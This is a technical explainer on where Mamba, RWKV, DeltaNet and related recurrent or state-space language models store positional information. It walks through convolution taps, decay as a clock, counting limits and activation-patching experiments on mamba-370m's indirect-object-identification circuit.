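# Where recurrent and state-space language models store positional information

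## Word order in models without position embeddings

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Word order matters to that prediction because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but are likely to be followed by different text. Transformers, the dominant design, combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention, and most receive the order of the tokens as an extra input. Recurrent models process a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. State-space models (SSMs) are recurrent models whose memory update is linear. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023). It has no attention layers or position embeddings, yet its output depends on word order, and researchers have tried to find out which of its parts are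 responsible.

### Why attention alone ignores order

Attention computes query, key and value vectors from the vector at each token. For a given token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Suppose that in "dog bites man" the weights at "bites" are 0.5 for "dog", 0.2 for "bites" itself and 0.3 for "man". In "man bites dog", each word has the same query, key and value as before, which gives the same weights. The layer adds the same three terms in a different order, so the output at "bites" is identical in the two sentences.

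*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that if a transformer has no positional signal, reordering its input only reorders its outputs in the same way, however many layers it has. The proof concerns attention in which every token can attend to every other.

Models that generate text use a causal mask, which restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. With the mask, "bites" combines with "dog" in "dog bites man" and with "man" in "man bites dog", so the outputs differ. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) states as a proposition that masked attention is not symmetric under reordering of the tokens. One masked layer still can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "bites dog man" at the last token, because that token draws on the same set of words in both. A second layer can distinguish them, because the vectors it receives for "dog" and "bites" already reflect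 the words before them.

The causal mask has a large effect in practice. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causally masked transformers of 1.3 billion parameters with and without position embeddings. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.10 without embeddings and 13.05 with learned ones. In a model that fills in blanks and has no causal mask, leaving out the embeddings raised perplexity from 4.06 to 147.18.

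The usual remedy is to supply position explicitly. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), adds a vector of sines and cosines computed from each token's index to that token's embedding. Rotary encoding (RoPE) instead rotates the queries and keys, so that position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens, as *Translution* (2025) explains.

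Mamba layers seem to make the remedy unnecessary even for attention layers that sit beside them. *Jamba* (2024) describes a hybrid model, one that mixes attention layers with Mamba layers, and compares versions of 1.3 billion parameters with and without RoPE. Benchmark results were similar, and the average log-probability on web text was -0.516 for both. The explanation offered is that the Mamba layers "presumably" provide position information implicitly. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) puts a Mamba layer at the start of its hybrids for the same reason. Neither comparison identifies the component at work or the form the information takes. As recently as September 2026, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), described the success of such hybrids as not well understood. (NoPE is the common abbreviation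 for attention without an explicit position encoding.)

### One Mamba layer, step by step

A Mamba model is a stack of identical layers around a residual stream. At each position, the stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to the stream. We write $r_t$ for the normalized residual vector at position $t$.

The layer first multiplies $r_t$ by a matrix, the input projection, to get a vector $u_t$ with $E$ entries, called channels. $E$ is twice the width of the residual stream. A second projection of $r_t$ feeds the gate, which the layer applies later.

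Next comes the short convolution. For each channel $e$ it takes a weighted sum of that channel's value at the current token and at the three tokens before it, and a nonlinearity follows:

$$x_{t,e} = \mathrm{SiLU}\left(b_e + w_{e,0}\,u_{t,e} + w_{e,-1}\,u_{t-1,e} + w_{e,-2}\,u_{t-2,e} + w_{e,-3}\,u_{t-3,e}\right)$$

Here $b_e$ is a constant and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. Each of the four weights, called taps, applies to one offset, with $w_{e,0}$ for the current token, $w_{e,-1}$ for the previous one, and so on. Training sets the taps, which are the same at every position of every text. The convolution doesn't mix channels. In a walk-through of the architecture on the forum LessWrong, Danielle and Paulo use a channel with weights 0.4, 0.7, -2.1 and 1.1, from the oldest token to the current one, and a constant of 0.2. If that channel holds 1 at the previous token and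 0 at the other three, the sum is -1.9, so the value at the current position now contains information about the previous token.

The result $x_t$ enters the selective SSM. Each channel has its own recurrent state $h_{t,e}$, a list of $N$ numbers, which the layer updates and then reads:

$$h_{t,e} = \bar{A}_{t,e} \odot h_{t-1,e} + \bar{B}_{t,e}\,x_{t,e}$$

$$y_{t,e} = C_t\,h_{t,e} + D_e\,x_{t,e}$$

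Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The decay $\bar{A}_{t,e}$ consists of $N$ factors that determine how much of the old state is kept. $\bar{B}_{t,e}$ determines how the current input enters the state, $C_t$ determines how the state contributes to the output $y_{t,e}$, and $D_e$ is a learned weight that scales the current input's direct contribution to the output. The largest of the original Mamba models has 2.8 billion parameters, with $E = 5{,}120$ and $N = 16$, so the state of one layer consists of 81,920 numbers regardless of the text's length.

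The word "selective" refers to the fact that the decay, the write and the read all depend on the current token:

$$\Delta_{t,e} = \mathrm{softplus}(W^{\Delta}_e \cdot x_t + b^{\Delta}_e), \qquad \bar{A}_{t,e} = \exp(-\Delta_{t,e}\,\exp(A^{\log}_e))$$

$$\bar{B}_{t,e} = \Delta_{t,e}\,W_B\,x_t, \qquad C_t = W_C\,x_t$$

$W^{\Delta}_e$, $b^{\Delta}_e$, $A^{\log}_e$, $W_B$ and $W_C$ are learned parameters, and $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$ is always positive. That makes the exponent in the second formula negative and keeps the decay between 0 and 1. $\Delta$ is a step size, a leftover from the differential equation in continuous time from which Gu and Dao derive the recurrence. Its role is easiest to see in a special case they work out, with one number per state ($N=1$) and simple fixed values for the other parameters:

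$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. When $g_t$ is near 1, the layer discards its memory and stores the current token. When it is near 0, the memory barely changes. Because the old memory shrinks at each update, the order of the inputs affects the result.

The gate then multiplies $y_t$, channel by channel, by the SiLU of the second projection of $r_t$. An output projection maps the product back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) write the whole block this way in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, with the convolution and the SSM on one path and the gate on the other.

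Only two of these operations use information from other positions: the short convolution, through its taps for earlier tokens, and the SSM, through $h_{t-1}$. The normalization, projections, nonlinearity, gate and final addition work on each position separately. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls the exchange between positions "token cross-talk" and names the same two routes. The convolution comes first and its output sets the SSM's decay, write and read, so the two routes are not independent.

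Gu and Dao reject the gate as a third candidate because, although it depends on the token, it does not act along the sequence. One of their experiments supports this. In selective copying, a model must reproduce certain tokens separated by random amounts of filler. A non-selective SSM reached 18.3 percent accuracy by itself and 56.4 percent inside the full Mamba block, which includes the gate. A selective SSM without a gate reached 97.0 percent.

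### Three meanings of "positional information"

Papers use "positional information" to mean several different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. In "dog bites man", a model might represent that "man" is the third token, which is absolute position, an index counted from the start of the text. It might represent that "man" comes two tokens after "dog", which is relative position. Or the vector at "bites" might contain the information that "dog" occurred, because some component moved it there from the earlier position. In this last case, no activation needs to contain an index or a distance.

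Researchers who want to show that a model stores absolute position usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a token's index from its activations. Haviv and colleagues did this for indices from 0 to 1,023 in their transformer without position embeddings. After the first layer the probe did no better than chance, but by the middle layers it was about as accurate as on a model with learned position embeddings. Such a probe could infer the index from the words themselves. To guard against this, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy trained theirs on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on the digits 0 to 4 (*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, 2025).

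Even a clean probe result shows only that the index is available. To show that the model uses it, one would have to change the stored index without changing the words and find that the output changes as if the token had moved. Haviv and colleagues instead shuffled the tokens before the one to be predicted, and the average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the positional information it has acquired. The result shows that the model's predictions depend on token order, but shuffling changes the tokens' distances and neighbours as well as their indices, so it cannot show that the model uses absolute position in particular.

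An effect that depends on the relative position of two tokens should persist when unrelated text is added at the start, since this shifts both tokens by the same amount, but it should change when the gap between them changes. Recency bias, the tendency of nearer tokens to count more or to have more similar vectors, could provide this information. Zuo and colleagues measured how often the current token's vector is more similar to a nearer token's vector than to a farther one's. In most of their models, the rate rose from around 50 percent in the embeddings to more than 80 percent after one layer of masked attention. The rate also rose in untrained networks, so the signal is a by-product of the architecture, and trained models may or may not rely on it.

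Evidence that content has moved from one position to another has to come from an intervention at the destination. If information about "dog" has reached the position of "bites", replacing the relevant activation there should change the output as if the first word had been different.

The last two senses are easy to confuse in the case of a short convolution. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) observes that convolutions inherently capture relative positions within their width. This is an accurate description of the operation, since a tap at offset -1 always reads the previous token. But the offset is a property of the weights, and the tap gives the current position a scaled copy of the neighbour's content. This doesn't establish whether a later layer could recover the distance from that copy.

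### Patching

Patching, also known as interchange intervention or resample ablation, is the main tool for interventions of this kind. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is "Paris", and saves the internal activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved clean value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. In Mamba, the chosen activation can be the residual vector at one position, the output of a convolution, or the recurrent state itself.

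A common way to score the result starts from the logit difference, $LD$: the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The normalized score is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The score is 0 when the output behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt and 1 when it behaves as it does on the clean prompt. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, -4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso define their score on the same scale but plot 1 minus the score, so high values in their charts mark patches that push the model towards the corrupted answer.

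They also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses an invented circuit to show why the direction matters. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head's clean output doesn't bring the answer back, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's does. In the reverse direction, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The second test can miss components that back each other up,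 because if either can do the job, corrupting only one has no visible effect.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines whether a patch can reveal anything about position. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". If the corrupted version begins "Mary and John" and has Mary do the giving, the answer becomes "John", who is still the second person named. The patch can then trace the recipient's identity but not the position of the name. If only the second "John" changes to "Mary", the answer is again "John", but he is now the first person named. Identity and position have both changed, so either could explain a strong effect. An experiment that only swaps one name for another can therefore show where a model stores the name, but not that the model represents a position.

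### Associative recall and induction

Much of the evidence on Mamba comes from a small artificial task, associative recall. The model receives pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must produce the matching value. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, give this example:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The answer is 3, the token that followed C the first time. The same problem arises in ordinary text. In Gu and Dao's example, a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, so "Potter" is a good prediction when "Harry" recurs.

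The recall task depends on order, because without it nothing links C to 3 more closely than to 9. But the only order that matters is that 3 came directly after C, and the pair can appear anywhere in the sequence. A model can solve the task by moving content one position forward, without recording any index, so success at recall is not evidence that the model stores absolute position.

Induction solves the task in two steps. First, the model brings information about C to the position of the 3 that follows it, so the vector there holds both "3" and "preceded by C". When C recurs at the end, the model searches for an earlier position marked "preceded by C" and copies the token there. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) explains that transformers do this with a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about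 each token into the next position, and the later head does the search.

Arora and colleagues distinguish induction, in which one layer joins C and 3 at the position of the 3 and a later layer uses the pair, from direct retrieval, in which a single layer brings the answer to the final C and no joined pair appears at the 3 between layers. To tell them apart by patching, the experimenter corrupts the first C, then restores the clean residual vector at one position between two layers. If restoring it at the 3 recovers the answer, the model had joined key and value there. If the answer returns only when the vector is restored at the final C, the earlier layer had already delivered the answer. Because patching tests only the vectors between layers, a Mamba layer classified as direct retrieval could still join C to 3 internally, with its convolution forming the pair before its recurrence stores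 it.

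## What the convolution and the recurrence can each say about distance

A Mamba layer carries information between positions through a short convolution and a recurrent state, and most of the limits on what each can carry can be worked out from the layer's equations without experiments. The convolution gives each nearby offset a fixed weight and has no access to tokens farther away. The recurrent state can carry information from the start of a text to its end, but the weight of an earlier token depends on every token after it.

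### Fixed offsets in the short convolution

In the channel from Danielle and Paulo's walk-through, the convolution always multiplies the previous token's value by -2.1. If another token comes between that token and the current one, the weight becomes 0.7. The convolution therefore responds to exact relative position within its width, and every weight beyond that width is zero.

The output of one channel still doesn't reveal the offset. In this channel, a value of 3 two tokens back contributes 2.1, and so does a value of -1 one token back. Another channel in the same walk-through has weights of 0, -0.3, -0.7 and 0.1, from the current token to the oldest. If the input projection feeds both channels the same feature, the value of 3 contributes -2.1 to this second channel and the value of -1 contributes 0.3, so the two outputs together distinguish the cases. A later layer could recover the offset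 from such a pair of channels, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that training produces one.

A convolution of width $k$ reaches $k-1$ tokens back. Each further layer adds another $k-1$ tokens, because its input vectors already contain information from earlier tokens, so $L$ layers reach $L(k-1)$ tokens back. With Mamba's width of 4, one layer reaches 3 tokens back and ten layers reach 30. If the recurrent states carried nothing, the model would have no information from beyond this range.

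Stacked convolutions have a fixed maximum reach, but they no longer have a fixed weight for each offset. Over two layers, information from four tokens back can arrive in steps of 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. If the layers only computed weighted sums, these three paths would add up to one fixed weight for offset -4. But Mamba applies a nonlinearity, a gate and several projections between one convolution and the next, so each path's contribution varies with the text.

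The convolution also carries a small trace of absolute position. Mamba fills the positions before the first token with zeros, so some taps multiply zeros at the first three positions. The same word can therefore produce a different output there than it would later on. In one layer, this affects only those first $k-1$ tokens.

### Decay as a clock

To see how the recurrent state treats distance, start from an empty state and apply the update repeatedly. After the first token the state is $\bar{B}_{1,e}\,x_{1,e}$. The second update multiplies this by $\bar{A}_{2,e}$ and adds $\bar{B}_{2,e}\,x_{2,e}$. Continuing to position $t$ gives

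$$h_{t,e} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(\bar{A}_{t,e} \odot \bar{A}_{t-1,e} \odot \cdots \odot \bar{A}_{j+1,e}\right) \odot \bar{B}_{j,e}\,x_{j,e}$$

Token $j$'s contribution to the state is multiplied by all the decays after $j$ by the time it reaches position $t$, where $C_t$ reads the result to produce the output. In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write the weight of token $j$ at position $t$ as the product of this cumulative decay and the match between $\bar{B}_j$ and $C_t$. Both $\bar{B}_j$ and $C_t$ depend on content, and they play roles similar to a key and a query in attention.

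In Mamba the cumulative decay has a simple form. Write $\alpha_{e,n} = \exp(A^{\log}_{e,n})$ for the rate at which entry $n$ of channel $e$ fades. Since each decay is an exponential, multiplying the decays means adding their exponents:

$$\prod_{u=j+1}^{t} \bar{A}_{u,e,n} = \exp\left(-\alpha_{e,n}\,(\Delta_{j+1,e} + \cdots + \Delta_{t,e})\right)$$

The sum of the step sizes $\Delta$ acts as elapsed time, and what token $j$ wrote fades as that sum grows. Because the layer computes $\Delta$ from the tokens, the amount of fading per token depends on the text. With a decay rate of 1 and steps of 0.1, 37 percent of the original contribution remains after ten tokens. With steps of 0.001, 99 percent remains. Gu and Dao intend this behaviour, which lets the layer pass over fillers such as "um". In a channel that passes over them, "dog" has nearly the same weight at "bites" in "dog um um bites" as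 in "dog bites", although it is three tokens away instead of one.

The cumulative decay also doesn't depend on the order of the intervening tokens. *Symmetry in Time* (Shikder, Dey and colleagues, 2026) analyses recurrent layers in which each token multiplies every entry of the state by a number. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so if the tokens add nothing to the state, every ordering of the same tokens produces the same state. Mamba does add to its state, so the theorem doesn't apply to the state as a whole, but it does apply to the cumulative decay. If two tokens between "dog" and "bites" swap places and keep their step sizes, the contribution of "dog" at "bites" stays exactly the same. In a full Mamba layer, the swap may change the step sizes a little, because the layer computes them after the convolution has mixed neighbouring tokens.

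Some trained layers have a strong decay. Jiang and colleagues studied a 12-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba and attention layers and answers questions about long videos. They tried to keep only the quarter or so of video tokens that mattered most to a question. Ranking tokens by the full weight lowered average accuracy by up to 8.1 points, and ranking by the content match alone worked better. In some layers the cumulative decay had pushed the weight of early tokens close to zero, however relevant they were. Weight falls steeply with distance in those layers, but the result doesn't show that the model uses the fall to work out how far away something is.

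### Old and strong, or recent and weak

Decay is an ambiguous measure of distance because a weak recent input and a strong older one can leave the same value in the state. Suppose one entry of the state has a fixed decay of 0.5 per token and now contains 1. An input of 1 at the current token would produce this value, and so would an input of 4 two tokens ago.

A second entry with a different decay can distinguish the two cases. If it has a decay of 0.9 and receives the same inputs, it contains 1 in the recent case and $4 \times 0.81 = 3.24$ in the older one. For a single input at distance $d$, the ratio of the second entry to the first is $(0.9/0.5)^d = 1.8^d$, regardless of the input's strength, so a ratio of 3.24 corresponds to a distance of two tokens.

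The same comparison can recover the order of two inputs. Let token A write 1 and token B write 2, and compare the sequences AB and BA:

| Sequence | Entry with decay 0.9 | Entry with decay 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.9 × 1 + 2 = 2.9 | 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5 |
| BA | 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8 | 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.0 |

If the strengths are unknown, 2.9 in the slower entry doesn't identify the inputs, because an older input of 2 followed by a newer input of 1.1 also gives 2.9. But the difference between the two entries is always 0.4 times the older input. The difference is 0.4 for AB, so the older input was 1, and 0.8 for BA, so it was 2. A Mamba layer can compute this difference in one step, because $C_t$ takes a weighted sum of the state's entries.

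Two entries are no longer enough to recover three unknown inputs. Recovering the last $m$ inputs takes $m$ different decays, and even then the oldest inputs are hard to read because their weights are so small.

Gu and Dao build this variety into every channel. They initialize the rates of the $N$ entries to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the typical step size to a value between 0.001 and 0.1. With $N = 16$, at the start of training, the slowest entries keep 99.9 percent of their content per token and the fastest keep about 20 percent. Training can change all these values.

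The entries of one channel share the same step sizes, however, so comparing them can reveal the sum of those step sizes but not how many tokens it covers. To measure distance in tokens, the model would need a channel whose step size hardly varies with the text. The formula for $\Delta$ permits this, since the constant $b^{\Delta}_e$ can outweigh the part that depends on the token, but whether trained models contain such channels has to be measured.

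### Counting from the start

For absolute position, the state would have to change at every token in a way that doesn't depend on the words. In the simplest version, an entry with a fixed decay $a$ receives an input of 1 at every token:

$$h_t = 1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{t-1} = \frac{1-a^t}{1-a}$$

The state grows with $t$, so in principle its value identifies the position. But moving from position $t$ to $t+1$ changes it by only $a^t$. For $a = 0.99$, this change is about 0.37 at $t = 100$, when the state is about 63, and about 0.00004 at $t = 1{,}000$, when the state is close to its limit of 100. The states at neighbouring positions then differ by less than one part in a million. In 32-bit arithmetic the state would stop changing after roughly 1,200 tokens, and any noise from the text would hide the count much sooner. A slower decay postpones the problem: with $a = 0.999$, the change is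 still 0.37 at $t = 1{,}000$ but falls to 0.00004 by about $t = 10{,}000$.

An LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design that is much older than Mamba, can avoid the fading. Its memory cell follows

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

where the forget gate $f_t$ determines how much of the old content to keep, the input gate $i_t$ determines how much to add, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is the proposed new content. The network computes the two gates separately. If both are 1 and $\tilde{c}_t$ is 1, the cell increases by 1 at each token and nothing fades. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that this makes the LSTM a counter, which can also count down, pause or reset. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative, has a single gate $z_t$ that keeps a share $z_t$ of the old state and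 adds a share $1-z_t$ of the new content. It can't keep everything and add something as well. Its values stay between -1 and 1, which rules out unlimited counting at finite precision.

Weiss and colleagues tested the difference by training small networks to recognize strings of $n$ copies of "a" followed by $n$ copies of "b", with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to $n = 256$. The GRU began to accept strings with one "b" too many at $n = 39$, well within its training range. Plots show individual LSTM cells rising and falling with the count. These cells drift in long strings because the trained gates come close to 1 without reaching it, so a cell might go up by 0.99 and down by 0.98.

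Balanced parentheses are a harder test, since the count must rise and fall many times. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. The LSTMs made no errors in nine of ten runs and reached 99.98 percent accuracy in the other, while the median for GRUs was 84.38 percent. These tasks reward counting directly. A network trained to predict ordinary text could also count tokens, but its training may not reward doing so.

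Mamba's place in this comparison depends on the version. In Gu and Dao's special case with one number per state, a single gate controls both forgetting and writing, as in the GRU. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) describes Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, in the same way. It contrasts Mamba-2 with xLSTM (a modern extension of the LSTM) and Gated DeltaNet, which both have independent gates.

The full Mamba layer is more flexible because training also sets the rate $\alpha_{e,n}$, which affects the decay but not the write. With a rate of 0.0001 and steps of 0.1, an entry loses only about 1 percent of its value over 1,000 tokens and still receives a substantial input at each token. It could therefore serve as a counter over many thousands of tokens, but training would have to reduce the rate from its starting value by a factor of at least 10,000.

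*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that SSMs can implement counters in principle. Its definition allows a decay of exactly 1 and a state that grows without limit, whereas Mamba's formula keeps the decay below 1. The paper also proves a limit that applies to Mamba: an SSM whose decays are never negative cannot determine, for strings of every length, whether the number of ones is even. On a string of only ones, the layer's outputs converge as the string grows, so the outputs for $N$ and $N+1$ ones become impossible to distinguish. This happens even if the state keeps growing, because normalization shrinks the difference between large neighbouring counts. Later layers may therefore be unable to read position from a count even if it doesn't fade. States that rotate as well as shrink, as in Mamba-3, can count in cycles, so part of this limit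 doesn't apply to them.

### Token shift in RWKV and convolutions in DeltaNet

Other recurrent language models also pair a local operation with a long-range state, but they divide the work differently. RWKV is a family of such models, and Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, introduced its local operation, token shift. Before the model computes a key, for example, it blends the current input with the previous one:

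$$k_t = W_k\left(\mu_k \odot x_t + (1-\mu_k) \odot x_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the block and $\mu_k$ contains one learned blending weight per channel. Other vectors have their own blending weights. Token shift is a convolution with two taps that sum to 1. Each RWKV block applies it once in each of its two parts, so the shifts alone reach two tokens back per block, or 24 tokens back across the 12 blocks of the smallest model.

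The blend can link adjacent tokens within a single layer. In the recall example from the previous section, the key at the position of the 3 can come mostly from the preceding C while the value comes from the 3 itself, so the state stores 3 under C. *Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about versions 5 and 6 of RWKV and compares token shift to a causal convolution of size 2. In version 6 the weights of the blend depend on the text, but the offset is still exactly one token. Version 7 returned to fixed blends to speed up training.

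RWKV's long-range part originally handled distance more simply than Mamba does. In the 2023 model, a token at position $i$ enters the state's output at position $t$ with weight $\exp(k_i - (t-1-i)w)$, before normalization, where $w$ is a learned constant for each channel. The decay with distance is therefore the same in every text. The weight still confounds a token's strength with its age, because a token one position farther away has the same weight if its key is larger by $w$. In the smallest model, many of the learned decay factors in the first layer are near 0, which limits those channels to the most recent tokens, and several in the last layers are near 1. Part of this pattern comes from the initialization.

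Version 6 replaced the constant decay with decays that depend on the text, so the effect of distance depends on the product of the decays at each step, as in Mamba. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the decay in version 7 as an implicit positional encoding. Version 7 also keeps the decay above about 0.545, so decay alone cannot erase the state in one step. Like the offsets of a convolution, the decay describes the weights but does not show whether later layers recover a position from them.

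DeltaNet is the clearest contrast, because the basic version has no clock. Its state is a matrix $S_t$ that stores values under keys. At each token the layer partly removes what it had stored under the current key and writes a new value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $k_t$ has length 1, and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the write. Suppose the layer stores a value under some key and all later keys are perpendicular to it. The removal step then leaves the stored value unchanged, whether ten tokens have passed or ten thousand. If the same key recurs with $\beta_t = 1$, the old value disappears at once. Forgetting therefore depends on which keys came later rather than on how many. It can also depend on the order of those keys, because these matrices, unlike Mamba's decays, can give a different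 product when multiplied in a different order.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, say that linear attention, which includes DeltaNet, lacks positional information. They add short convolutions after the query, key and value projections. In models with 340 million parameters, the convolutions lowered DeltaNet's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.08 to 28.24 and raised its accuracy at extracting facts from documents from 4.5 to 12.8 percent. In gated linear attention, which has a decay that depends on the text, the convolutions raised perplexity from 28.65 to 29.47. These results would fit the idea that convolutions are most useful to a layer with no decay to indicate distance, but two architectures at one size are weak evidence for it. DeltaNet also solved a hard version of associative recall perfectly without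 convolutions, so it must have another way to link a key to the value that follows it.

### What experiments could distinguish

Sarrof and colleagues show by construction that a recurrent state can replace a convolution. Their sequences alternate between an instruction and a bit. At each instruction, the layer sets its decay to 0 and stores the new token, and at each bit it sets the decay to 1 and writes nothing. At every bit, the state therefore contains exactly the preceding token, which a convolution could also supply through a tap at offset -1. Sarrof and colleagues note more generally that an SSM layer can simulate a local convolution. Evidence that a model links adjacent tokens therefore doesn't show whether it does so through the convolution or the state, and the experimenter has to intervene on each separately.

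If the convolution carries the link between two adjacent tokens, corrupting only what passes through the tap at offset -1 should break it. Moving the tokens one position further apart should shift the dependence to the tap at -2, and beyond three tokens a single convolution should have no effect. If the state carries the link, the effect should fall gradually with distance and depend on the tokens in between. Two fillers with the same number of tokens but different step sizes would then have different effects. A single convolution can't produce this difference once the filler is longer than its reach.

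The size of an entry in the state depends on both how strongly a token wrote it and how long ago. An experimenter could therefore test whether a model uses decay to measure distance by scaling up everything an old token wrote to the state by the same factor. If later layers rely on the size of a single entry, the output should change as if the token had moved closer. If they compare entries that decay at different rates, the ratios stay the same, and so should the apparent distance.

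If a model tracks absolute position with a fading count, probes should be accurate early in a text and get worse later, at a rate that depends on the model's slowest decays. Replacing the text with other text of the same length but with different step sizes should also shift the probe's estimate of position. A counter like the LSTM's would show neither effect, apart from some drift.

A recurrent layer can in principle do the same work as a convolution, so retraining a model without its convolution tests whether the model learns that substitute in practice. Success would show that the convolution is replaceable, but the original model may still have used it. If the retrained model fails, the likely reason is that training did not find the substitute or that the model had no layer available for it.

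## Finding the layers where tokens exchange information

Every layer of a Mamba model has a convolution and a recurrent state, so every layer could move information between tokens. Testing both parts of each layer at each position is slow, so researchers usually start with a coarser search for the layers that matter to one task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran such a search on mamba-370m, which has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47.

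### Choosing a task and corrupting it

The search needs a task that the model can already solve. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose indirect object identification, in which the model names the person who receives something. In their format, a prompt such as "Friends Anna, Paul and Maria went to the park. Anna and Maria gave a book to" has the answer "Paul". Mamba-370m gets about 96 percent of such prompts right and is the smallest Mamba model that does well on them. The task requires an exchange between tokens because the model predicts the answer at the final "to", many tokens after the only mention of "Paul".

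The names should also appear at the same positions in every prompt, so that the experimenter can average results at each position. Every name in these prompts is a single token, and three of the four sentence templates put the names in the same places. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used only those three templates for their maps of layers and positions.

They then corrupted the prompts in five ways. In three of them, a new name replaces the recipient, who comes first, second or third in the opening list. In the other two, one of the givers changes, so someone else becomes the recipient. For example, with "Paul and Maria gave a book to", the answer becomes "Anna". Because each corruption affects different positions, they kept the five sets of results separate and averaged each over 80 prompts. They scored each patch by the normalized logit difference.

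They also tried prompts with two names and found the results misleading because the task was too easy. The model only had to rule out the giver, whereas with three names it has to rule out two people.

All five corruptions swap one name for another, so the search can find layers that carry names but can't show whether those layers also represent the names' positions.

### Patching and removing single layers

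For each layer and position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the layer's input in the clean run with the input from the corrupted run. They changed only the copy that this layer received, not the residual stream itself. Changing the stream would have passed the corrupted vector to all later layers, and the map would have shown where the stream contains the name rather than which layer uses it. The largest effects came from layers 0 and 39.

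A second test removed whole layers by setting their output to zero. This test has no corrupted prompt, so it measured the probability of the right name among four candidates, which is 83 percent in the intact model. Layers 0 and 39 were again essential, but most of the others were dispensable. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso repeatedly removed whichever layer reduced accuracy least, they could take out about half of the layers with little loss. The same was true of GPT-2 Small, a transformer.

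Neither test shows that a layer moves information between tokens, because a layer can also change the vector at a name's own position, and later layers may depend on that change.

### The layers that must pass information on

To isolate the exchange between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first kept all 48 layers from passing on the clean information by replacing the convolution's input at every position with its value from the corrupted run. They then restored the layer that improved accuracy most, then the next best, and so on until accuracy reached about 90 percent. They did this separately for each combination of corruption and template and got a small set of layers each time.

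Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every set. Layer 39 was always restored first and had a large effect. Layer 0 appeared in only 18 percent of the sets.

Layer 0 can matter without moving information between tokens because every later layer receives its output through the residual stream. Those 47 layers have adapted during training to the sum of the embedding and layer 0's output, so setting that output to zero gives them an unfamiliar input at every position, even if layer 0 processes each token separately. Patching layer 0's input at a name's position makes it process the wrong name, and the later layers receive the result at that same position. Researchers suspect that the first layer of a transformer helps combine the tokens of multi-token words. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that their single-token names would not require this, so layer 0 might move more information in other texts.

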